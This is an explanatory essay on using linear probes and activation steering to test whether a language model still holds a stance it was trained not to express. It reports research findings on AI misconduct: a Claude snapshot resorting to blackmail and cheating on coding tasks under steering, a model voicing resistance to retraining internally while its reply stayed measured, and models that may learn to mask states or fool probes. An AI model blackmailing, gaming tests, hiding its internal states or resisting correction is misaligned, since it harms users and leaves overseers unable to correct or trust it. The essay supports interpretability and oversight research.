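# Using linear probes and activation steering to test whether a language model keeps a stance it was trained not to express

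## What is being asked, and the two tools used to answer it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that takes a stance, meaning a position for or against something on a contested topic. Its developer can later train it to stop expressing that stance. This training is called suppression, regardless of what it changes inside the model. Asking the model afterwards whether it still takes the stance provides little evidence, because the training changed how it answers. Researchers therefore examine the numbers the model computes while it processes text. They use linear probes to read those numbers, and activation steering to change them and observe what the model then writes.

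In an invented example, a campaign consultant asks an early version of a model for a short advertisement aimed at undecided voters, and the model replies that it would rather not help sway people who are still making up their minds. Customers complain, so the developer trains the model further. The later version writes the advertisement without comment, and if a user asks whether it minds, it answers that it is happy to help. The missing objection shows that the training worked, since the goal was to remove it, but doesn't yet show what became of whatever produced the objection.

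### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every list using information from earlier tokens. The list for "voters" can therefore contain information about which voters the user means and what the user wants done. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

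An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and token. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for partisan leanings. That model has 32 layers, and each activation at the layer Tam studied holds 4,096 numbers. Activations are computed anew each time the model runs on a text, while the weights stay the same between runs. The weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine what each layer does to the lists passing through it. Training means adjusting the weights.

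### What training rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests. Developers then turn it into an assistant, mostly by two methods. In fine-tuning, they supply example replies and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In preference training, the model writes several replies, people or another model judge which are better, and developers adjust the weights to make replies like those more probable. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

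Either method could train the model in the example to stop expressing its objection. The developer could fine-tune it on a few thousand requests, each paired with a plain advertisement, or train it on rankings that place the plain advertisement above the one that opens with an objection. Both methods change weights deep inside the network, but the score that drives the change depends only on the text of the reply. The network can therefore earn the same score whether it has lost the objection or only stopped expressing it.

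Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how it wants them to think and behave in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses this document in training to produce synthetic text and to rank responses. Both uses operate on text, but Anthropic also examines its models' internal activations. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, probes ran on every transcript during most of post-training. Staff sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed, but they never used probe scores as a direct training signal. There is good reason not to, because a model rewarded for low probe readings may simply learn to produce them, and the probe would then no longer be useful as evidence.

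### Reading activations and pushing on them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For the advertising example, a researcher would collect texts that object to such advertisements and texts that defend them, run both sets through the model, record the activations, and fit a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe then labels new texts correctly, the stance is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes identified the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from a single vector representing the whole sentence. Because a probe changes nothing in the model, it can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

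Activation steering tests whether a property represented in the model's activations affects what the model writes. It requires a direction in the space of possible activations along which the property varies. The weights of a fitted probe give one such direction, and there are other ways to find one. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is generating text, or removes the part of each activation that lies along it, which is called ablation. If the output changes in a relevant way, the direction has at least some influence on what the model writes. The researcher has to run the model to find out what a given change does. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, many non-linear transformations separate a middle layer from the output token, so a change at that layer doesn't map directly onto words.

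Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) combined reading patterns in a model's activations with steering. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the activations. The patterns tracked more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the researchers raised the stated dose towards a lethal one. The researchers then steered the model by adding patterns to its activations. In a set of staged scenarios, an early snapshot of the model used blackmail 22% of the time, and adding the "desperate" pattern raised that rate. The same pattern made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and in some of those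 runs its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical throughout.

The desperation result shows that something inside a model can influence its behaviour without any sign of it in the text the model writes, which is the possibility that matters most here. But desperation is not a stance, and no one had trained this model to hide it for the experiment, so the case differs from that of a model trained not to voice an objection.

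### What may have become of the stance

At least five things could be true of the advertising model after its training.

The stance may be gone, meaning that nothing in the activations marks the request as objectionable any more. The best-controlled experiment on the question suggests that erasing a stance takes far more training than stopping a model from expressing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that avoided some of its rules (half of them, in the main experiment). The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules. But a deleted rule and its permitted synonym still gave nearly identical activations, and the models still interpreted deleted rules correctly when they appeared in the input. That ability decayed only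 after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The time to silence was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, while the time to forgetting was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore roughly double the time to silence and quadruple the time to forgetting. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a transformer that had learned from bilingual text and was then trained on one language only. These results concern grammar rules and languages, so it would be rash to apply the numbers to stances. But the experiment suggests that a stance may still be there at one stage of a training run and gone at a later one.

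Or the model may still represent the stance, and the stance may still shape what it does. The advertising model might write weaker copy for undecided voters than for committed ones, or choose a different task when it can. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found a loosely similar pattern in how one family of Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. Over three generations, outright refusals fell from 25% to zero, while slant towards the official account rose to its maximum. Anyone who counted only refusals would have concluded that the censorship had ended. The similarity is loose because these were successive models, not one model before and after suppression, and they were censoring history rather than hiding an objection.

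A third possibility is that the model represents the stance, so a probe can find it, but nothing the model does depends on it. Tam argues for something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, where RLHF seems to have left a partisan direction in place but cut its usual connection to the output.

Training may also have replaced the old view with a new one. The model might now see advertising to undecided voters as a normal and even useful part of an election. Some developers would call that success. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it hopes Claude will understand and ideally agree with it, not merely adhere to it.

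Finally, there may never have been a stance, only text that sounded like one. Base models produce such text freely. In Tam's test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and a criticism of the Democrats. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". A single set of convictions probably doesn't explain both answers. More likely, each opening resembled a kind of text in the model's pretraining data, and the model continued in that style. Similarly, the early advertising model may have objected because a conscientious assistant in a story would have.

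The table shows what to expect under each possibility, on the generous assumption that the probe detects the stance and not just the topic. Results are compared with those from a control model, a similar model that never held the stance and goes through the same tests.

| State after training | Probe on the later version | Steering the later version |
|---|---|---|
| The stance is gone | Finds no more than in the control model | Ablation changes nothing; adding the direction does no more than in the control model |
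| Represented, still shapes behaviour | Finds the objection | Ablation changes the advertisements or the choice of tasks |
| Represented, no effect | Finds the objection | Ablation changes nothing; adding the direction may bring the objection back |
| Another view has replaced it | Reads "in favour", or nothing if the new view is not a simple opposite | Depends on whether the new view lies along the same direction |
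| There never was a stance | May find the objection anyway | May bring back the objecting words anyway |

In principle, a probe can show whether the model still represents a stance, and ablation can show whether that representation affects its behaviour. It is easy to miss cases where another stance has replaced the original. If the model has moved from "this is wrong" to "this is not my decision", a probe built to sort objections from defences has no suitable label for the new stance, so the original will seem to have disappeared rather than changed.

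It is even harder to tell whether the model ever had a stance or only produced text that sounded like one, because a model needs some representation of an objection to write a convincing one, or even to follow someone else's. Neither tool can resolve this using the later version alone. A researcher would have to check whether the objection showed in the earlier version in anything besides its wording, such as the tasks the model chose or the effort it made. Such evidence bears on whether the model endorsed the stance, meaning it held the stance as its own view, which is a stronger claim than that the stance is decodable.

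### Who wants to know, and who can find out

Anthropic has written that if Claude comes to disagree with the constitution after genuine reflection, "we want to know about it". A developer could reasonably not care, as long as the model writes the advertisements. Anthropic also commits to trying to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and it already collects feedback on the document from current models. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first model to criticise the rule that it must follow its hard constraints even when it considers them unethical.

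The company that asks these models for their opinions also trains them. If preference training happened to rank uncomplaining answers higher, criticism could disappear from the models' feedback whether or not whatever produced it had changed. The LessWrong post *Opus 4.7 Part 3* makes a similar complaint about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, saying that it answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. In the emotion study, Anthropic warned that training a model not to express an emotion may leave the emotion's representation intact and teach the model to mask it.

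Examining a model's activations does not settle such cases on its own. In one simulated session Anthropic describes, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to a particular kind of retraining. The model declined in measured terms and disavowed sabotage. For the same passage, a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions returned phrases such as "resist unjust shutdown". The tool is known to make things up, and Anthropic cautioned against confidently reading these phrases as the model's internal stance. The whole conversation was about autonomy and retraining, so the tool might have picked up only the subject. Anthropic treated the mismatch as suggestive evidence of some gap between the model's internal reaction and its reply.

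Anthropic could look inside the model because it has the weights. Both tools need them, since a researcher who can only send prompts and read replies can't read or change a model's activations. *Claude and performative uncertainty* makes this point about an experiment in which suppressing features linked to deception made a model claim conscious experience more often. The researchers could steer only Llama 3.3 70B, because GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed to outsiders. Independent work on silenced positions has the same limit. Tam could compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training because the weights of both versions were available, and the nine open models that Frank tested have between 3.8 and 9.4 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. An outsider who wanted to test the advertising model would need the weights of the later version, and preferably of the earlier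 one too, so if the developer released neither, only the developer could run the test.

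## How a probe for a stance is trained and read

Researchers building a probe for the advertising model's objection have to start with the early version, because they can label that version's replies by whether they contain the objection. Published probes for political stances are mostly built in the same way, with datasets ranging from 552 labelled prompts to 190,491 labelled tweets.

### From labelled texts to a score

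The researcher first collects groups of texts that differ in stance and in as little else as possible, because the fitting procedure will use anything that separates them. Pairing texts on the same subject helps. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, so both halves of their data cover the same events.

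Every text then needs a label, which may be a category, such as 1 for an objection and 0 for a defence, or a score on a scale, such as the strength of the objection. The labels alone define what the probe is trained to detect, so if they record something other than the stance, the probe will learn to detect that instead.

The researcher also has to choose which token and layer to read. Hu and colleagues used the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several token positions in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The tokens at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply gave nearly identical results, while an average over the tokens of the request did worse. The choice of layer mattered more than the token position. The probe's predictions correlated with the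 labels at about 0.6 at layer 2, and the correlation rose until it levelled off at a little over 0.8 between layers 26 and 35. The researchers chose the layer using separate data, since picking the layer that does best on the final test would overstate how well the probe works.

Fitting means finding a weight for each number in the activation. If x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant offset, the probe's score is w · x + b: multiply each number by its weight, add up the products, and add the offset. Logistic regression, the usual choice when the labels are two categories, converts that score into a probability that the text belongs to category 1:

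$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

It then picks the w and b that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where y is the label of each text. The sum grows whenever the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred texts can fit accidents of its training data, which is called overfitting.

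When the labels lie on a scale, researchers usually prefer ridge regression. It minimises the squared distance between score and label plus the same penalty, and the best weights follow directly from a formula:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here X is a table with one activation per row, y is the column of labels, and I is the identity matrix. The formula has no offset because the researcher first subtracts the average activation from each activation and the average label from each label. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, XᵀX has no inverse, and adding λI makes it invertible.

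The simplest method is to average the activations of each group and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{y_i = 1} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{y_i = 0} x_i$$

With two groups of equal size, labelled +1 and −1, the ridge regression direction turns towards this difference of class means as λ grows. The difference of means is a good choice when texts are scarce. It is often a good choice for steering too, because it is the average difference between the two groups' activations, whereas a fitted classifier may put weight on one component of the activations only because it cancels noise in another.

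Logistic regression usually classifies better than the difference of means. Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight open models and reported average accuracies of 92% to 96% for logistic regression and 64% to 92% for the difference of means. Part of that gap may exist because the logistic probe had a fitted offset, while the difference-of-means probe classified texts only by the sign of the activation's dot product with the direction. Without an offset, if every activation lies on the same side of zero along the direction, every text gets the same label, even when the two groups are cleanly separated.

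The researcher tests the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. In cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into parts and uses each part in turn to test a probe fitted on the others. Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe labels correctly. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.90 for its best probe on Llama 3.1 8B. But accuracy depends on the mix of labels. If nine in ten test requests drew an objection, a probe that always answers "objection" would be 90% accurate.

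AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The partisan probe that Tam used reached an AUC of 0.935, which means that a Republican tweet outscored a Democratic one in about 93.5% of such pairs. If further training lowers every score by the same large amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but every text may fall below the old cutoff, which would reduce accuracy to 50% with balanced groups. Anyone who applies a frozen probe (one fitted on an earlier version of the model and left unchanged) should therefore report both AUC and accuracy. For labels on a scale, researchers use a correlation between scores and labels. Spearman's correlation compares only their order.

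A probe's score for a single text is hard to interpret because its zero point and units depend on the data the probe was trained on. Differences between the scores of matched texts are safer to interpret. Gilg and colleagues paired harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topic and reported the difference in score. On Gemma, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower.

### Labels from authors and from assertions

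Labels that record who wrote a text are easy to collect. Tam's probe was trained on tweets by members of Congress, labeled by the author's party, so a tweet congratulating a local football team counts as Republican if a Republican posted it. A high score means that the text resembles what Republicans write, not that the model agrees with it.

Hu and colleagues labelled each statement by what it asserts. They argued that a single left–right label combines separate positions, since a party can be far right on immigration and left-leaning on economics. They split the label into four dimensions: equality versus market in economics, globe versus nation in diplomacy, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. The statements cover 17 topics, and each dimension has its own direction at each layer.

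The mixing shows up inside the models. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality (left) had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority (right), while at layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. These directions came from another method, which takes the main axis of variation in the differences between paired statements. The high correlation at layer 8 means that a probe there could confuse a call for redistribution with a call for stronger policing.

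On test statements from the same data, a probe trained on a plain left–right label was nearly as accurate as the separate probes. On statements from other sources, it fell behind while the separate probes stayed accurate. These statements were not a fully independent test, because they came from the 8values political quiz and the media-rating site AllSides, which had also supplied the definitions of the four dimensions and the headlines. Even so, a single label could cause a similar problem for the advertising model. "Objects to the advertisement" could combine unease about persuading undecided voters with a general reluctance to discuss politics, and a probe trained on that one label would not show which of them survived the training.

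Hu and colleagues also used their directions to steer Mistral-7B. They gave it a statement in favour of taxing the rich to help the poor, steered its activations towards the political right, and converted each layer's activation into the words it would make most likely. In the middle layers the most likely words became negative, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced them, as in "this is a subjective question". This is a small example of an evaluation that is present in the middle of a network and missing from the answer, although the steering had produced the negative evaluation and no one had trained the model to drop a particular view of taxation for this experiment.

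### Labels from the person a model imitates

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) for a statement by a named politician. They supplied the start of the reply, up to the words "said that", and recorded activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement. They used one prompt each for the president and everyone who served in the 116th Congress, 552 people in total.

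The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard political science measure based on roll-call votes. The method places legislators on a map, with those who vote together more often closer to each other. Kim and colleagues used only the map's first dimension, which political scientists interpret as running from liberal (−1) to conservative (+1).

The researchers trained a separate ridge probe on each attention head. Attention heads are the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and each produces a short vector. Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it had 1,024 probes. The researchers fitted each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. On held-out politicians, the best single probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation with the actual scores of 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861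 in Vicuna. Averaging the 32 best probes raised this slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes, so little was lost by using a weighted sum. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

A model could achieve this if it had memorised the scores of famous politicians. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting, to prompts that asked for a statement from each of 400 news outlets. They compared the results with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst. The correlations were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720, so the probes had found something more general than politicians' voting records.

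Names still account for much of this result. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, reproduced it on Llama 2 and two newer models, with correlations of 0.833 to 0.881. Nourji then asked the models to spell each politician's name backwards instead of writing a statement. Probes fitted on that task, which has no political content, still reached 0.682 to 0.771. For members of the European Parliament, whose names probably appear less often in English text, the ordinary prompt gave only 0.415 to 0.667. Much of what the probe picks up seems to be the model's knowledge of which side a politician is on, which a model can have without taking a side itself.

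Steering along the probes' directions also changed what the models wrote. Kim and colleagues added each probe's weights to the output of its attention head at every generated token, scaled by a strength α between −30 and 30, while the models wrote about nine issues such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 resulting essays, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample of 21 essays. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. In Llama 2, steering worked in the first 21 layers but had almost no effect in later ones. Most of the text was incoherent when α was above 30 or below −30.

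When the researchers ran the probes along essays token by token, the score turned liberal where an essay gave the arguments for immigration and conservative where it gave the arguments against. The score followed the position being described, and a balanced essay describes both. On neutral prompts about policy, the average scores of all three models fell slightly on the conservative side of zero, yet the raters found the models' unsteered essays liberal. These results came from different prompts, so they need not conflict, but they are a good reason not to treat a score of zero as neutral.

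It is also uncertain how well such a direction works on tasks other than the one it came from. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested directions of this kind on other political tasks. According to Nourji, they worked for detecting bias but not for simulating how people vote.

### When a probe does better than the model's answers

Probes trained on a model's imitations of people can also predict a distribution of answers instead of a single score. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used real people's answers to opinion questions as labels. They trained probes to predict from the activations how a given group's answers to a question were distributed, such as 60% in favour and 40% against. Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions matched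 the human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did.

The information appeared quickly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the unembedding, the final step, which turns the last activation into a probability for each token. They also found attention-head features that respond to particular groups, and changing those features moved the models' answers towards or away from those groups' opinions.

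No one had trained these models to hide what they represent about public opinion, yet their activations contained more information about it than their answers showed. Some gap like this may be normal, so a probe that outperforms the later advertising model's answers wouldn't show that training had suppressed a stance. The test needs a comparison with the early version or with a model that never objected.

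The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on survey data and the model's output layer was not. The result also depends on which output is measured. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the percentages a model states when asked how a population would answer with the probabilities it gives to the answer options. The stated percentages matched the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities reflected how the model itself would answer. A probe for public opinion may therefore beat the probabilities partly because they don't measure public opinion.

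In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested a probe on a single attention head in Mistral-7B. The probe's predictions were on average 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were, but they recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any particular question. Swapping the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, so the model also made little use of the group it was supposed to represent.

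### Labels from the model's own choices

The labels so far describe an author, a statement, a politician or a demographic group, not the model itself. A probe for the model's former stance needs labels from the model's behaviour, collected before training suppressed the stance.

Gilg and colleagues came closest to this. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let each model choose which to complete. They used many such choices to calculate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then fitted a ridge probe to predict the utility from the model's activations when it processed the task alone. They used 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for setting λ and another 1,000 for testing.

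On unseen tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, and at 0.834 and 0.872 when the test tasks came from topics absent from the training data. A probe could score well just by recognising the topic, since a model might prefer coding to fiction, for example. To check for this, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a program that represents the content of a task but makes none of the choices. This probe did worse, and the difference was larger on unseen topics.

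A probe's direction can predict well without steering well. In Gemma, the researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As they moved the steering strength from the negative to the positive end of the range, the share of choices for the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. In Qwen, where the probe predicted better, similar steering barely changed the choices.

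This differs considerably from testing for a stance a model was trained not to express. The labels record which tasks a model picks rather than its positions on a contested matter. No one had suppressed the preferences, and the scores shift when the model adopts another persona. But the method could transfer to the advertising model, provided the early version's answers make reliable labels.

A label based on a single answer may record the model's reaction to the phrasing rather than its stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put each political question to several models in three wordings and took the majority answer as the stance. Every model reversed its answer at least once, and Mistral did so in 11 cases. Labellers also need clear rules for reading the answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instructs its labeller to judge a model's stance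 towards the opinion in a tweet, and not to go by the topic or by whether the tweet is true. By the same rule, merely mentioning disclosure laws for political advertising does not count as an objection.

### A probe for the advertising model

The developer would begin with perhaps 2,000 requests for advertisements, varying the audience, issue, party and tone independently. If the early version objected to every request that mentions undecided voters and to no others, the labels "objects" and "mentions undecided voters" would match on every request, and no fitting method could separate them. The set therefore needs requests that share an audience but that the early version treated differently. For example, it might have objected to an advertisement designed to frighten undecided voters but written, without objection, one that lists the candidates' positions for them.

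The natural place to read the activation is the last token before the reply, because the text up to that point is identical for both versions. At a token inside the reply, the probe could simply detect the early version's words of objection, which the later version no longer writes. A given version produces the same activation at that last token each time it processes a request, even though its sampled replies differ, so labelling each reply 1 or 0 could give the same activation both labels. The developer could instead sample 20 replies to each request and use the share of them that object as the label. Ridge regression suits this kind of continuous label, with the layer and λ chosen on requests set aside for that purpose. Different wordings of a request should go into the same part of the data, or the test would include near-copies of the training texts.

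The developer would then test the probe on requests about issues absent from its training data and report the Spearman correlation. The developer could also compute AUC and accuracy by comparing requests that nearly always drew an objection with those that almost never did. A text encoder fitted to the same labels would show how well the content of a request alone predicts the objection. Another useful test would be to insert a quotation from a critic of political advertising into requests that the early version accepts even with the quotation included. If the score jumps, the probe is detecting any objection in the text, regardless of who made it. A second probe, trained for general reluctance about politics, would show whether its direction can be distinguished from the first probe's.

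An outsider with only the later version's weights and saved replies from the early version could use those replies as labels, but would have to fit the probe on the later version's activations. A good result might then mean only that the later version still distinguishes the kinds of request the early version objected to from other requests.

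## How overfitting and topic features mislead a stance probe

A high score supports even that modest conclusion only if the probe has learned something that holds beyond its training texts. Overfitting can prevent this, but adding more training texts fixes it. The probe can also learn a topic confound, a feature of the subject matter that correlates with the stance, and adding texts doesn't help if the correlation is just as strong in the new ones.

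### Why 48 texts fit any labels

Suppose a researcher takes 48 texts, records an activation of 4,096 numbers for each, and labels each text +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. To match every label, a probe needs weights w for which w · x equals the label of each activation x, which gives 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have infinitely many solutions, however the coin landed.

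In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to label p points in N dimensions so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups perfectly. Take one such labelling and add a new point. If some separating boundary can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise only one label works for the new point. There are C(p, N−1) labellings that double in this way, because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. Therefore

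$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

and applying this repeatedly gives

$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{k}$$

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2 to the power p−1, so C(p, N) is 2 to the power p, the number of all possible labellings. For 48 texts in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 281 trillion labellings, and a linear probe can fit every one. It could also fit any labelling of the 2,000 requests suggested for the advertising model, so its accuracy on its own training data would be worthless as evidence. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The share of separable labellings falls to one half only when p reaches 2N, or 8,192 texts here.

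### Shuffled labels and held-out categories

Frank demonstrated the problem on real models in a study of Chinese censorship. The study used 24 politically sensitive prompts about Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and Covid, each paired with a similar question on a topic unrelated to the party. A ridge probe separated the two groups with 100% training accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. But in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, probes for food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music also scored 100% at all 12 layers tested. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random 200 times and refitted the probe, it still reached 100% from layer 3 onward, despite the ridge penalty.

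In cross-validation, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on held-out prompts, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. The activations evidently contain some pattern that matches the true labels, but these scores don't show what the pattern is. A probe trained to distinguish food prompts from technology prompts would presumably score well too, since each subject has its own vocabulary.

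Frank therefore ran a harder test, fitting the probe on five of the six categories and testing it on the one left out. Average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100%. Frank concluded that the models represent a general concept of political sensitivity and not just a handful of subjects.

The test sets were tiny, however. Frank lists between two and eight test prompts per category, but those numbers add up to 24, half of the 48 prompts. The scores fit sets twice as large. For example, 94% on Tiananmen is 15 right out of 16. If the sets were that large, Hong Kong and Covid had four test prompts each, and a probe that guessed would get all four in a category right one time in sixteen. The averages of 97.9% for Qwen3-8B and 99.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini each reflect a single error among the 48 prompts. Phi-4-mini's average is higher because its error fell in a larger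 category.

Frank also chose each model's best layer from these same test results, which tends to inflate the score. When scores are averaged over a band of middle and later layers fixed in advance, GLM-4-9B drops from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini from 99.0% to 83.3%. The other six models stay within 6 points of their best-layer scores.

Every sensitive prompt concerns China, so a probe that only detects China or its ruling party could pass the test on any held-out category. A larger sample would not fix this more basic problem. Frank's interpretation may be right, but topic detection could also explain the probe's success on these prompts. Adding harmless questions about Chinese railways or cooking to the controls would help.

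Passing the test also doesn't show that a model censors anything. Phi-4-mini, Frank's Western control, did as well as the Chinese models. Frank therefore treated detection as easy to achieve and used ablation to find out what a model does with what it detects. A control model for the advertising example could probably pass a similar test without having objected to anything.

Small samples distort directions as well as scores. Frank measured the cosine between the direction for political sensitivity and the direction for harmful requests. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the model Yi-1.5-9B, it was 0.83 when Frank estimated the harm direction from 8 pairs of prompts, and 0.06 with 120 pairs. A researcher who used only 8 pairs would have concluded that the model represents the two concepts almost identically. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs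 for such comparisons.

### How a topic can pass for a stance

A small model of an activation shows how a topic confound works:

$$h = a\,s\,u + b\,t\,v$$

The stance s is +1 if the early advertising model objected to the request and −1 if it did not. The topic t is +1 if the request mentions undecided voters and −1 otherwise. The directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and a and b set how strongly stance and topic show up in the activation. Let a = 0.5 and b = 2, so the topic is four times as strong. Half the requests drew an objection, half mention undecided voters, and the correlation between s and t is 0.8, which means they agree on 90% of requests.

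Among requests that drew an objection, t averages 0.8, so the mean activation is 0.5u + 1.6v. Among the others it is the exact opposite. The difference of means is therefore

$$w = 1.0\,u + 3.2\,v$$

and the probe's score for a request is

$$w \cdot h = 0.5\,s + 6.4\,t$$

The topic term is always larger in magnitude than the stance term, so it determines the sign of the score. The probe is right whenever topic and stance agree, which gives it 90% accuracy.

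If further training erases the stance completely, then a = 0 and the score becomes 6.4t. Its sign is the same as before for every request, so accuracy is still 90%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the objection had survived.

If the developer tests the probe on balanced data, where objections are equally common for both audiences, accuracy falls to 50%, even for the early version, because the stance never determined any of the predictions. Testing on balanced data exposes the fault, but to fix it the developer has to balance the training data too. The topic then averages out and w becomes 1.0u, so the probe scores 100% on the early version and has no stance signal to detect in the later one.

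| Training data | Test data | Measure | Stance present | Stance erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Correlated | Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Correlated | Correlated | AUC | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Correlated | Balanced | Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Correlated | Balanced | AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | Balanced | Accuracy | 100% | 50% |

AUC captures some of what accuracy misses. While the stance is present, requests that drew an objection score one point higher than the others within each audience, so the ranking contains some information about the stance even though the score's sign doesn't. Once the stance is gone, the ranking depends only on the topic. But an AUC of 0.90 on the correlated data would still look like strong evidence for a stance that no longer exists.

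Part of the blame lies with the difference of means, which takes no account of the correlation between the two features. Ridge regression does, and with no penalty and no noise it puts all its weight on u. With a penalty, the ratio of the weight on v to the weight on u is

$$\frac{1.6\,\lambda}{0.72 + 0.5\,\lambda}$$

where λ is here the penalty divided by the number of training texts. Once λ exceeds about 0.12, the topic decides every prediction again, and as λ grows the ratio approaches 3.2, as in the difference of means. Random variation in the activations affects the weights in much the same way as a penalty. A better fitting method therefore helps, but balanced data are safer.

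Something similar happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied ResNet50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They trained a probe for each of 148 objects, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. For horses, for example, they then gathered images that the probe had mistaken for horses and trained another probe to recognise those images, with no horses in its training data. On fresh images, half of which showed the object, probes trained this second way were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

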